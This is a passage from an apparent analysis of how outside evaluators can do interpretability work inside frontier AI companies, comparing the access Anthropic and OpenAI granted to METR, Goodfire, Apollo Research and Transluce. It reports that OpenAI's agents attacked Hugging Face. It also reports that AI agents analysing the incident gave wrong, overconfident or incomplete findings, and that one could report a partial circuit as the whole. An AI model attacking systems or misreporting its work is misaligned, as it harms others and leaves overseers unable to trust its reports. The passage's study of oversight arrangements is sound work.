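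After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated. According to Mother Jones, they had six days on site in total and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Their report described the judgement and reliability of the agents doing this analysis as significantly worse than those of human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that these agents' findings often left out key details or were wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand.

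Those agents were analyzing records of an incident, not the inside of a model. Ablation might suit an agent better, because the agent can learn from an experiment that its guess is wrong, but may not notice that it has misread a log. But an overconfident agent could still stop at round 4 of the name investigation and report the first 30 heads as the whole circuit, so the person outside should ask for the tests as well as the explanation. Rounds 7 and 8 return only 8 kB in total, so a human researcher could repeat them for every important claim.

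Security rules would also limit what an agent could do. The SL5 Task Force's draft standard requires code to be tested and signed before it runs near the weights. An agent could choose among signed tools, but it couldn't write a new program and run it immediately. A developer might also allow only its own models into the protected system. An outside evaluator would then depend on an agent made by the company being evaluated, which is another reason to keep the final tests under human control.

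### What evaluators inside the companies can see

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to bring outside evaluators into their companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If that included the access interpretability employees have, outsiders could run every analysis in the first table. The terms announced since offer less access and include little about weights or activations.

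Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. CNA's October report, *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, lists customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture as exclusions. Keeping the architecture secret would be hard if METR worked directly on internals, because the length of a single residual-stream vector reveals the model's width. METR could still use tools that return scores, labels or answers after an ablation, if Anthropic provides them. Anthropic hasn't said publicly whether it does, at least in the terms CNA reported.

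Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and METR has the highest. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report, which requires no interpretability tools.

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The protocols in the post include a secure, on-site environment, which could in principle resemble RAND's isolated room. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes a list of what assessors may receive, including model checkpoints, source code and training data, depending on the evaluation. "Access to checkpoints" could mean reading the weights, running experiments on them or only sampling text from them.

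The four assignments make this somewhat clearer:

| Organization | Assignment | Stated access | Model internals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfire | Monitor and debug training runs | Analysis of internals with its own platform | Yes, extent unknown |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples from checkpoints, records of training and testing, monitoring records | Not mentioned |
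| Apollo Research | Check whether models work against their developers | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems, tools and computing power | Unclear |
| Transluce | Review OpenAI's own alignment tests | Those tests | Not mentioned |

The first three rows follow the terms quoted from OpenAI in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). The fourth comes from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, which describes a six-week on-site project.

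METR may explore the chosen training run, setting its own priorities and repeating its searches and experiments, but its assignment doesn't mention internals. Goodfire has access to internals, but its assignment is mainly to help OpenAI's researchers improve their models. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, though he welcomes the extra help with interpretability. Goodfire describes its access as deep, and Mother Jones objects that nobody has explained what that means. Both criticisms are fair if Goodfire's project is judged as an independent assessment, but it is still the most relevant of the four as a test of whether outsiders can do interpretability research inside a frontier company.

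Limits on access to employees and internal messages could also slow exploration, even where technical access is good. Boise State Public Radio quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. She argues that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. In circuit work, an engineer who can explain an odd result may save several rounds of experiments.

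The companies have also discussed having their own staff watch evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Having staff watch would make long interactive sessions more expensive, which favours submitted jobs. The bar on working at two laboratories at once would make it harder to compare circuits across companies' models, unless each company ran the same reviewed program and released the results.
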